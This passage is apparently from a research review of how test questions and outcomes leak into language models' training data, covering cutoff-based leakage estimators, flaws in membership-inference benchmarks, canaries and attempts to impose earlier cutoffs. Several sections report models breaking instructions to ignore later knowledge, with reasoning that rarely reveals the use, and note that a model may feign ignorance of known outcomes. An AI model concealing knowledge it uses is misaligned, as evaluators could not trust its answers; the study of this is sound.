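At the highest dose, the inflation was 0.010 for the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 for the hardest. The formula predicts greater inflation on harder questions, and its predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of ten comparisons. It overestimated the inflation on the hardest questions, where the model used much less of what it had read (*w* was about 0.16, versus about 0.5 on easier ones).

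Repeating test questions more often in pretraining data also raises scores more. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed published results for Hubble, a set of models whose makers inserted test questions into the pretraining data a known number of times. For the model with 8 billion parameters, one copy raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points.

At the artificial cutoff, the estimated jump was 0.052 for the copy that had seen the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. The method detected the leakage but overstated it, since the true inflation averaged 0.024 across the treated questions. One cause was that 83% of the outcomes planted in the documents were "no", which made the model more inclined to answer "no" to everything. This side effect did little harm on the older questions, where "no" was usually right, but it raised the model's error by 0.028 on the newer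 ones, where 35.5% of the answers were "yes". A jump can therefore reflect higher error after the cutoff as well as lower error before it. Zhang and Stadie call the jump a "contamination footprint" and suspect that ordinary training data would produce a smaller side effect.

The simple before-and-after comparison would also have given the right answer here, since the gap was 0.053 for the contaminated copy and 0.001 for the clean one. The experiment shows that a jump can reveal leakage, but not that the estimator can correct for a recency effect, because the clean copy had almost no gap to correct.

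### Cross-model tests and what a null leaves open

With real models, the true effect of memorisation on the score isn't known in advance. Zhang and Stadie tested four models for a jump in score at each model's own cutoff, comparing questions from the 90 days before it with questions from the 90 days after. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 served as controls.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Jump | 95% confidence interval | Power floor |
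| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |

None of the jumps is significant, but the power floors in the last column show that this rules out little. The power floor is the smallest real effect that the test would detect 80% of the time. It is 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate, made up of 1.96 standard errors to reach significance and another 0.84 so that 80% of estimates exceed that threshold.

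The planted documents caused a jump of 0.052. If leakage had caused a jump of that size in the first three models, the test would have had only about a 25% to 50% chance of detecting it in each. The controls are also imperfect because their own cutoffs are in January 2026. They may have memorised many of the same outcomes, in which case subtracting their scores would remove some of the leakage the test was meant to detect.

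In a separate test, Zhang and Stadie used GPT-5 as a control for five models that had done better on questions from before July 2025 than on later ones. After the adjustment, no model had a significant positive gap. The estimated gap for Qwen3.5, the main target, was 0.020. It rose to 0.055 when they replaced GPT-5 with the much older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, but was still not significant. Qwen3.5's reported cutoff is "2026", so the model may have seen outcomes from before and after July 2025. If leakage raised its scores equally in both periods, this test would not detect it.

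### Jumps on programming problems

The estimators did detect contamination in LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems on which GPT-4o's performance was already known to fall. As controls, Zhang and Stadie used models with 2025 cutoffs, whose training data may include problems from both before and after the older models' cutoffs. GPT-4o's success rate jumped by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at the five other dates tested.

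The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o than for Claude. When Zhang and Stadie adjusted for the difficulty of the problems, GPT-4o's jump stayed at 8.9 points, while Claude's fell to 7.9 and was no longer significant. They also tried to estimate the inflation for all the older problems, but the implied corrections for two versions of GPT-4o ranged from −17.5 to +17.2 points, depending on the curve they fitted. They therefore report only the jumps.

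Tests of newer models on the same problems show how a control can fail. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 had no significant jump, but GPT-5 had one of −11.9 points. Zhang and Stadie treat this as a failure of the comparison, because GPT-5's performance had changed over time differently from that of the controls.

### The jump in GPT-5.5's forecasts

ForecastBench archives the forecasts that models submitted before each outcome was known. These forecasts can't contain leakage, so they provide a better control for GPT-5.5. Zhang and Stadie took archived forecasts by two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, and had GPT-5.5 answer the same questions later.

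GPT-5.5's advantage over its relatives was 0.078 larger on questions that resolved in the 90 days before 1 December 2025 than on those that resolved in the 90 days after (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The main weakness of this estimate is that only 60 questions resolved before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it.

The estimate assumes that GPT-5.5's advantage would otherwise have stayed about the same across the cutoff. After the cutoff, it shrank by only 0.0015 a month, and allowing for this trend reduces the jump to 0.074. The advantage would have had to shrink by at least 0.026 a month to bring the lower end of the interval to zero. The estimate could also be off because some archived forecasts were made closer to the outcome, which makes them easier. When Zhang and Stadie balanced the time between forecast and outcome, the jump rose to 0.108, but this used only 31 questions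 from before the cutoff.

They also varied the assumed cutoff. If the real cutoff is 1 December, moving the assumed date later should shrink the estimate predictably, because exposed questions then make up a similar share of the questions on both sides of that date.

| Assumed cutoff | Measured jump | Expected if the real cutoff is 1 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 days earlier | −0.017 | 0.042 |
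| 30 days earlier | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 30 days later | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| 60 days later | 0.005 | 0.007 |

The later dates fit very well. The estimate for 60 days earlier does not, but it has only 18 questions before the assumed cutoff. The method also produces false alarms. It gave a significant jump of 0.030 at 1 April 2026, where GPT-5.5 has no known cutoff, and jumps of up to 0.048 in size at other dates without a cutoff. The December jump is larger than all of these.

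The data OpenAI collected as late as February 2026 would, if anything, make the jump smaller, since it could have helped GPT-5.5 on questions from just after 1 December. The good fit at the later dates suggests that the data had little effect on these forecasts. It may have been mostly unrelated to current events.

### A recall date in June and a jump in December

Jia found an effective cutoff of June 2025 for GPT-5.5's recall of market movements. If both results hold, an evaluator relying on that date would have treated the autumn 2025 questions as unseen, even though leaked information was improving the model's forecasts on them.

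The two results can both be right because the tasks are so different. Jia gave the model only a date and asked how the market had moved. A ForecastBench question names an event, explains how it will be judged and asks for a probability. This gives the model much more to connect with what it has read, and the event may have received more coverage than an ordinary month in the market. The model also doesn't have to remember the outcome well enough to state it. By the formula, a memory that moves a forecast only from 0.40 to 0.46 gives 19% of the full benefit. Jia likewise argues that a test's clean period depends on the task, and does not present the June date as a limit on everything the model knows.

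The December result covers only part of the gap between the dates. Its 60 older questions resolved between early September and the end of November, so it provides no evidence about July or August. It does not show that every autumn question was exposed. It also does not show that the average inflation was 0.078, because the jump in the planted experiment was about twice the true inflation. The comparison also assumes that GPT-5.5's advantage over its relatives did not change around December for an unrelated reason.

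An evaluator who used OpenAI's reported cutoff of 1 December instead of the recall date would have avoided the autumn questions. The company's filing is a reason to exclude January and February as well. The model snapshot is dated 23 April 2026, so later questions are safe even if both the reported cutoff and the filing are incomplete.

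## How older and newer texts differ apart from exposure

Researchers have also relied on the cutoff to evaluate membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Writers could use it to find out whether a developer had trained a model on their books, and evaluators could use it to find tests that had leaked into the training data. To measure how well a method works, researchers need texts whose status they already know, but most developers keep their training data secret. In 2023, two research groups therefore labelled texts from before the cutoff as seen and texts from after it as unseen.

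If the dates are right, the newer texts are unseen, but they also differ from the older ones in the years, people and topics they mention, and sometimes in formatting. A method that picks up any of these differences will seem to detect training data.

### WikiMIA and Min-K% Prob

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia articles about events. It contains 394 articles created after 1 January 2023, labelled as unseen, and 394 created before 2017, labelled as seen because many models of the time trained on copies of Wikipedia. Shi and colleagues described the newer events as "guaranteed" to be absent from the pretraining data.

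They also proposed a detection method, Min-K% Prob. They reasoned that an unseen text is likely to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that a text from the training data is less likely to contain such words. Perplexity averages over all the tokens of a text, but Min-K% Prob uses only the *k*% with the lowest probabilities. If there are *E* of these, the score is

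(1/*E*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

summed over those tokens alone. A text counts as seen if its score is above some threshold. Shi and colleagues found that *k* = 20 worked best.

In an invented example, two passages have ten tokens each, and only the two least probable tokens in each passage count. In a passage about a storm in 2014, these tokens have probabilities of 1/50 and 1/200, which gives a score of −4.6. In a passage about an election in 2023, they are part of the names of two new politicians and have probabilities of 1/1000 and 1/4000, which gives −7.6. With a threshold of −6, the method classifies the storm passage as seen and the election passage as unseen. It would classify them the same way if the model had trained on neither, because the model could have learned about the storm from other pages.

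The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three seen texts score −2, −4 and −5 and three unseen ones score −3, −6 and −7. The seen text scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On WikiMIA, Min-K% Prob averaged an AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for plain perplexity.

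### Sorting the texts without a model

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested how much of this success could come from the texts alone. They trained a classifier on 80% of the texts to separate the two groups by word counts, then tested it on the remaining 20%. The classifier used no output from a language model, so its results could not reflect what any model had memorised.

On WikiMIA, the word counts gave an AUC of 0.988 for passages of 32 tokens and 0.994 for passages of 128. Years were among the most useful words, since an article about an event nearly always includes the date. The same check worked to some degree on every other collection tested.

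| Older and newer texts | AUC from word counts | Some of the most useful words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA, 128 tokens | 0.994 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| Excerpts from books | 0.937 | didn, wasn, hadn |
| Project Gutenberg books, without the first and last tenth | 0.889 | colored, mediæval |
| Full arXiv papers | 0.690 | 2007, 2010 |
| arXiv abstracts | 0.596 | training, github |

The Gutenberg result shows how hard it is to remove such differences. Some of the same researchers built that collection in 2023, choosing books first published between 1850 and 1910 for both groups. But Project Gutenberg had put the two groups online at different times, and its standard opening and closing text had changed in between. Even without the first and last tenth of each book, the classifier could usually tell the groups apart.

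*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared simple methods of this kind with the best published results on eight collections. On WikiMIA, with each method wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen texts, the best published method found 43.2% of the seen ones. A rule that only checked whether the latest date in the text was before 2023 found 52.3%, and a word-count classifier found 94.7%.

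The blind methods scored higher than the published ones on all eight collections, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of Wikipedia articles, the blind method's AUC was 0.799 and the published method's was 0.796. When the margin is this narrow, the test can't show whether the published method detected anything about training.

The flaw also affected claims about real models. To look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data, Shi and colleagues set their threshold using 50 older books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. They then tested 100 other older books and reported that, for nearly 90 of them, more than half the excerpts had been in the training data. But word counts could separate the old and new excerpts used to set the threshold with an AUC of 0.937, partly because some books had "did not" where others had "didn't". A threshold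 that separates old books from new ones would flag many old books whether or not OpenAI had used them. GPT-3 may well have trained on these books, but this test is poor evidence of how many.

### Two sets of unseen texts

Blind classifiers show that a method could succeed by detecting the age of a text. To test whether existing methods do this, researchers need to vary the age of the texts while holding exposure constant.

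Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, first compared seen and unseen texts from the same period. The Pile's builders had kept some documents out of its training portion, so these should differ from the training documents only in exposure. On Wikipedia articles, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.517 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. When Duan and colleagues replaced the unseen articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC rose to 0.719. For a method that compares the model's predictions with those of another model, the AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796. In general, the AUC rose as the time gap widened.

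They suggest that newer texts share fewer phrases with the training data. Another of their experiments supports this without changing the dates of the papers. From the unseen biomedical papers, they kept only those in which at most 20% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data. The AUC of Min-K% Prob rose from 0.512 to 0.792, although the model and the seen papers were the same. Meeus and colleagues later ran their word counts on papers filtered this way and got 0.783.

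*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test. It kept WikiMIA's newer articles but replaced the older ones with Wikipedia text from the part of the Pile not used to train Pythia. Both groups were unseen, so a method that detected only training data would have scored about 0.5. Min-K% Prob scored 0.7, about the same as on the original WikiMIA.

Even if the cutoff date correctly shows that the newer texts were unseen in training, comparing them with older texts may still measure the effect of age. The recency effect creates the same problem for test questions.

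Most of the models in these 2024 results were small by today's standards and had seen each text only about once in training. The near-chance scores on texts from the same period therefore don't show that current models retain nothing, and ERNIE-5.5-Flash's recitation of whole test questions shows that some retain a great deal. But the blind results don't depend on the model, so using better models doesn't fix the problem with the collections.

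### Sampling close to the cutoff

Taking all the texts from a short period around the cutoff can reduce differences due to age. Meeus and colleagues tried this with OpenLLaMA, whose training data is public. They compared arXiv papers from February 2023, the last month in the data, with papers from March. Word counts distinguished the two groups with an AUC of only 0.534, and the membership inference methods also performed close to chance.

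Texts written a month apart can still differ. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, and "iccvfinalcopy" comes from the template for a computer vision conference with a deadline on 8 March. Using a few distinguishing words, they identified 2.7% of the February papers while wrongly flagging 1% of the March ones. That is a weak result, but the best membership inference method identified only 2.5%.

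The larger problem is that the repair needs an exact cutoff for the particular source. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that a developer may have collected one source long before the official cutoff, so that texts from just before it are not in the training data at all. Newer data in post-training can cause the opposite error. Suppose that a share *u* of the texts labelled as seen are really unseen, and a share *v* of those labelled as unseen are really seen. If the mislabelled texts are otherwise like the rest, then

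measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − *u* − *v*)(true AUC − 0.5).

If half of the "seen" texts and a tenth of the "unseen" ones were mislabelled, a method with a true AUC of 0.70 would have a measured AUC of 0.58. If all of the "seen" texts were mislabelled and all of the "unseen" ones were labelled correctly, its measured AUC would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

Olmo 3's main pretraining data runs to December 2024, but its arXiv source ends in April 2023. Someone who compared arXiv papers from December 2024 and January 2025 would therefore mostly be comparing two sets of unseen papers, unless the web pages or PDFs in the data included them. With a closed model, an evaluator might not find out that one source ended earlier than the rest.

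Even with accurate dates, the result applies only to texts from just before the cutoff. Those are probably the hardest to detect, because few copies have had time to spread. The approach also needs a source that publishes many texts every month, so it works much better for arXiv, which adds more than 10,000 papers a month, than for crime novels.

### Blind checks since 2025

Newer collections often have the same flaw. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) ran blind checks on text and image collections, using simple features such as image texture.

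| Collection | Best published AUC | Blind AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA-24 (text) | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| WikiMIA-hard (text) | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| VL-MIA-Text, 32 tokens | 0.962 | 0.849 |
| VL-MIA-Flickr (photographs) | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA-DALL-E (images) | 0.840 | 0.999 |

On WikiMIA-hard, the published method outperforms the blind check, so it may have detected something beyond these simple features, though a better blind classifier might do as well. In the DALL-E collection, the seen images come from the web and the unseen ones are AI-generated, so age is not the main difference between them.

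Emelyanov and colleagues found another image collection, LAION-MI, mostly unaffected, but that may be true only of its images. Das and colleagues had already sorted many of its captions into seen and unseen by looking for odd characters, such as Russian letters. These were more common in the seen captions because a program had translated the unseen ones into English.

In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the result for the Flickr photographs with a different image classifier, which reached an AUC of 0.949. They then built a more balanced collection of 6,000 images, in which the seen and unseen images for each of three training stages came from similar sources and periods. They trained their own vision-language model on public data, so they knew which images it had seen. On this collection, the AUCs of ten membership inference methods ranged from 0.407 to 0.527.

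The lowest scores are too low to be chance level, which is how Miyamoto and colleagues describe them. With 1,000 images in each group, guessing usually gives an AUC within about 0.025 of 0.5. A score of 0.407 suggests that some difference between the groups biased the method towards the wrong answer. That score occurred at the training stage where the image classifier could still separate the groups best, with an AUC of 0.583.

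### Correcting for age

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats training on a text like giving a patient a drug. Ideally, researchers would train a model many times, sometimes with the text and sometimes without it. Another design needs only one training run, on a random selection of texts. In what the paper calls a "zero-run" evaluation, the evaluator does no new training and has only a finished model and some older and newer texts. A text's age then affects both its chance of being in the training data and its score, which statisticians call confounding.

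One correction for differences between older and newer texts gives more weight to newer texts that resemble older ones. A classifier estimates the probability π that a text with given features belongs to the older group, and each newer text gets a weight of π/(1 − π).

Suppose that there are equally many older and newer texts, that 80% of the older ones and 20% of the newer ones are formal, and that a model gives formal texts a score of 0.6 and informal ones 0.4, whether or not it trained on them. The average score is then 0.56 for the older texts and 0.44 for the newer ones, a gap caused by formality rather than memory. Since π is 0.8 for formal texts and 0.2 for informal ones, each formal newer text gets a weight of 4 and each informal one a weight of 1/4. The weighted average for the newer texts is 0.56, the same as the average for the older ones.

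Even and colleagues tested the correction on a small model they had fine-tuned on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration. When the unseen titles came from Donald Trump's second term, the uncorrected AUC was above 0.95. The correction reduced it to about 0.6, which matched the result for Biden-era titles kept out of training.

The method works only if the groups overlap. Weighting cannot make up for older texts that have no counterpart among the newer ones, and a few newer texts with very large weights can dominate the average. At π = 0.99, one newer text counts 99 times. The method is therefore poorly suited to WikiMIA, where word counts separate the groups almost perfectly. Choosing the features is also difficult. They have to capture every difference that affects the score, but capturing more differences makes a text's age easier to predict and reduces the overlap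 between the groups.

### Random assignment

A sounder approach is to choose the training texts at random. Age, topic and style then differ between the groups only by chance, and a classifier that sees the texts but not the model should score about 0.5. On the random split of the Pile, Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier scored between 0.481 and 0.551.

Few developers set texts aside in this way, but *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a substitute for open models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. It compares the texts a model had already processed at a chosen point in training with those it had yet to reach. Both sets come from the same distribution, so the comparison doesn't depend on when the texts were written. The paper applies this method to Pythia and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters.

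*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) instead scores each document with two OLMo 2 models at the same step of training. If only one model trained on the document, the document's age cannot explain the difference between their scores. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches seen and unseen texts by quality, period and wording, and includes a deliberately unmatched version for comparison. Matching is weaker than random assignment because it controls only for differences that researchers measured.

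None of these designs lets an outsider test a closed model, but an author can randomise before publishing. Zhang, Das and colleagues propose drawing a meaningless string, called a canary, at random from a large set and adding it to a document. Later, the author ranks all the strings in the set by how well the model predicts them. If the model did not train on the canary, the draw did not affect the ranking, so the canary is equally likely to be any string in the set. The chance that it ranks among the top *k* of *N* strings is then at most *k*/*N*. With 1,000 strings, the canary would reach the top ten by luck at most 1% of the time.

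This argument needs no cutoff date, but it does need the model's token probabilities. It also requires that nobody else copy the string, because the model could learn it from the copy. The model must also have learned the canary well enough for a test to detect it. When Meeus and colleagues tested strings planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a small French and English model, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.509 for strings repeated 10 times and 0.626 for those repeated 1,000 times. A high-ranking canary is therefore good evidence of training, but a canary may fail to rank high because it appeared too rarely.

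Test makers could also publish a random half of their questions and keep the rest private. If a model later did better on the published half, the age of the questions could not be the reason. However, equal scores would not show that the published half was unseen in training, because training on it could also raise scores on the private half, as happened with Olmo 3.

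## Imposing an earlier cutoff by instruction or by training

Random assignment helps only people who can plan it before training. Anyone testing a finished model needs questions from after its cutoff, and few exist for a new model. An earlier cutoff would let testers use decades of past elections, wars and price movements with known outcomes. Researchers have therefore tried to impose one, either by telling a finished model to ignore what it learned after some date or by training a new model only on older text.

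### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest method is to add an instruction to the prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using nine models with reported cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025. About 200 questions had resolved before the earliest cutoff, so every model could know the answers. Another 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could. Each model answered with and without an instruction to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. The researchers reasoned that if the instruction worked, the models would do no better on the older questions than on the newer ones.

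All nine models still did better on the older questions. The "52% performance gap" the paper reports is the share of a gap in Brier scores that remained after the instruction, not a difference in accuracy. The models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, and the instruction reduced this gap of 0.13 to about 0.07. (Li and colleagues label the two averages as scores with the instruction, but the averages match the scores without it much better.) The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because elections and wars get much more coverage.

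Asking the models to reason step by step changed little. The three models that their developers had trained to reason kept a larger gap (0.086) than the other six (0.064). This was almost never visible in their written reasoning, since an automatic check found no forbidden knowledge in about 98% of it. There were a few blatant slips, such as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications, giving a probability of 100%.

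Memory may not account for the whole 0.07. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would forecast everything from the start of 2023, at most 16 months ahead for the older questions but over two years ahead for the newer ones, so it should do worse on the newer ones anyway. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard (0.232 and 0.243), but they were using current news. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fall after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek did better on them (0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions after both cutoffs. So the instruction does fail, but the 52% figure may overstate how badly.

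Instructing a model to ignore what it learned about later years fails completely on well-known statistics. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked it to forecast whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in each quarter. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before that date and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though there can only have been about five such quarters.

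Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that a lower score would not have shown that the instruction worked. A model that gets a historical question wrong may be forecasting without knowing the outcome, or it may know the outcome and be imitating a forecaster who doesn't, and its answers fit both explanations. Fine-tuning a model to forget raises the same doubt, since someone who sees only its answers can't tell whether the knowledge is gone or hidden.

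A model that knows about later events can still be used safely for some historical tasks. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened later. It would not change when the task is to copy a reported figure out of a 2007 document, but it could when the task is to judge whether a 2007 article about house prices sounds optimistic, because a model that knows about the crash may read the article differently.

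Other researchers use alternatives to suppressing the knowledge. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) checks whether a model's forecasts are more informative where the model is more likely to recall the outcome. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects models' estimates of economic figures before their official release.

### The same figures under a false date

An evaluator can check whether a model obeys a cutoff instruction without asking questions about events after the cutoff. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) uses pairs of prompts with identical economic figures but different dates. In one pair, both prompts give an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, tell the model not to use any other knowledge from after May 2002, and ask for the interest rate a year ahead. The first prompt gives the date as May 2005, when these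 were the real US figures, and the second gives it as February 2030. A model that obeys the instruction uses no information about either date except these figures, so its forecasts should be the same for both.

They did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt, and compared the distributions. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth. The differences were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models mostly interpreted them as the start of a recession under the real date and emphasized inflation more under the false one. DeepSeek's explanations often appeared to rely on the figures alone.

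A failure doesn't prove that a model used the outcome. The models were told to ignore everything after November 2005, so a model that used the banking troubles of early 2008 broke the instruction without using information from after the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second test in which the forbidden period began on the forecast date. The models failed again, though they were now allowed to use what they knew about the months before that date. One explanation from this test does show knowledge of later events. Forecasting from August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

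### Recalling the cutoff first

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction by having the model write two short sentences before answering. The first restates its cutoff, and the second recalls relevant facts from before that date, with their years. These sentences are meant to steer which knowledge the model draws on without long reasoning, which can bring up later events.

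The gains were largest on multiple-choice questions that don't mention the forbidden event but whose answer depends on it. The table gives the share of these questions that each model answered correctly for the imposed cutoff.

| Model | Instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
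| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Even in the best result, the model got about three in ten questions wrong. The gains were also less consistent on direct questions about events, where the two sentences made GPT-OSS-120B slightly worse.

Asai and colleagues then asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with an imposed cutoff from zero to nine years before the event. The success rate rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer was always "no", so a prompt that just made the model answer "no" more often would also have scored well. To rule this out, the test would also need events from before the cutoff, for which the right answer is "yes". More importantly, the test measures only whether a model can withhold a fact it learned in training. A backtest would need a comparison of the model's forecasts with those of a model that never learned the fact.

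### Dates in the system prompt

A date in the prompt can change a model's answers even when the question has nothing to do with time. Many open models come with a template that inserts today's date into the system prompt, so an evaluator who runs the same test on two different days sends two different prompts. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured the effect on six models, using 96 questions from each of four standard tests. They removed all randomness from the models' output, so a second run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly.

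Changing the date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of the questions, about six per test, between right and wrong. Most of the switches cancelled out, so the median change in the score was only 2.3 points. The largest change was 24 points, on an instruction-following test where GPT-OSS-20B scored 49.0% with one date and 72.9% with another. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of the answers. None of the eleven evaluation programs that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default.

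Dates far from the present can hurt performance more. The researchers searched for harmful dates and found one in the year 3846 that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of general knowledge by 36.5 points. They attribute the Llama models' lower scores mostly to refusals. Dates in 1970 and 2000 come before every model's cutoff, but they had no more effect than random recent dates.

An evaluator who changes the date in a prompt and gets a different answer therefore can't assume that memory is the reason. Eliseev and Seleznev had partly checked for this. They gave their models a cutoff of August 2025, close to the models' release, so that there was almost no later information to ignore, and moved the forecast date as far as 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between the real and false dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, but the difference between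 the real and false dates remained when both prompts used the same month.

### Hiding names and dates

Masking removes the identifying details from the question instead of asking the model to ignore them. The evaluator replaces names, dates and sometimes numbers with placeholders, hoping the model won't recognise the case.

A model can often still identify the company and period from masked text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked a chief executive's statement to investors, leaving phrases such as "Our adjusted EPS of number_e increased" and mentions of design centers, a retail division and a recent change in tax law. GPT-4o identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. In a larger test, the model recognised the company in every masked statement from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also gave the right quarter and year 93.2%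 of the time. These companies are among the most discussed in the world, so most others should be harder to recognise.

A model can also infer the date from economic figures, as Claude Sonnet 5 often did. Replacing the date with a false one doesn't solve this. When Jia moved the dates on real economic data by five and a half years, all six of the 2026 models tested shifted their market forecasts towards what had happened around the false date.

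The change in score after masking is not a clean measure of memory. A model that fails to name the company may still use what it knows. For example, it might not recognise a particular hospital supplier but still infer from mentions of face-mask shortages that the year is 2020. Masking can also remove information that a forecaster legitimately needs, in which case a poor score is weak evidence about skill. Masking does not always lower scores, either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study by Glasserman and Lin in which forecasts from anonymised headlines beat those from the originals, even for the period covered by training, probably because general knowledge about a company distracts the model from the news.

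### Training on older text only

A model trained only on text from before 2008 cannot have learned about that year's financial crash. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes two series of small models built this way, with one model in each series for every year from 1999 to 2024. The two 1999 models were trained on 7 billion tokens of dated web pages, news and scientific papers published before 2000. This was so little text that one of them went through it more than 70 times. Each later model starts from the previous year's model and is trained further on only the new year's text.

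Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, instead trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler fetched them, which can be later than the date the text was written but not earlier. Publication dates are less reliable for keeping out later text. He, Lv and colleagues warn in a second paper, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), that digitised print sometimes carries the wrong date.

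Post-training is harder to keep free of later information, because people and models with present-day knowledge wrote most of the available instruction data. He et al. used GPT-4.1 to screen existing examples and kept about 425,000 that it classified with full confidence as containing nothing from after 1999. They used the same examples for every model in the series. They acknowledge that GPT-4.1 can make mistakes.

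Yan and colleagues had a DeepSeek model write new questions and answers from each year's documents. A script then rejected any question-answer pair containing a word that was not in the source document, apart from a fixed list of words such as pronouns and conjunctions. This would keep "COVID-19" out of the 2015 data, but it would not stop the DeepSeek model from using words in a document to state something that happened later. For example, a 2015 article about the American election campaign could easily contain "Trump", "won" and "president", which the model could combine to give the result of the 2016 election.

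To look for leaks, He and colleagues asked their instruction-tuned models to complete sentences about American presidents and major events. For the period before their cutoffs, the models got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right. They got none right for the period after. In the first paper, one model with a 2020 cutoff named Donald Trump as the winner in 2024, but he had already been president, so this is weak evidence of a leak. Yan and colleagues measured perplexity on company news and found that it rose after each model's cutoff year. Both checks would probably reveal a large leak but could miss a small one, just as four whole books went undetected in the *Lüshi-1840* corpus.

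The models are also weak. An automatic judge preferred the answers of He and colleagues' models only 12.6% to 16.8% of the time over those of an ordinary Qwen model of similar size, which was pretrained on about 31 times as much text. DatedGPT compares better with models of its own size, averaging 39.4% to 41.8% on seven tests, while the slightly larger SmolLM averages 41.1%. But on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, every version of DatedGPT scores between 23% and 26%, about what guessing would give. The version with a 2013 cutoff does hardly worse than the one with a 2024 cutoff, so the small size lowers performance much more than the early cutoff does.

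A series of this kind can help measure how much a model gains from later knowledge. Yan and colleagues had their models judge 61,290 sets of company headlines as good or bad news and simulated trading on the answers. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 3.20 when the previous year's model judged each year's news and 3.65 when the 2024 model judged all of it. Some of that gain may come from knowledge of later events, but the 2024 model also scores higher on language tests. In a similar trading test, He and colleagues found no significant difference between the Sharpe ratios of one of their dated series (4.80) and the much larger Llama 3.1 (4.90), and they concluded that later knowledge gave only a modest advantage. A model probably remembers one share's movement on one day far less well than it remembers economic growth.

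### Which model the result is about

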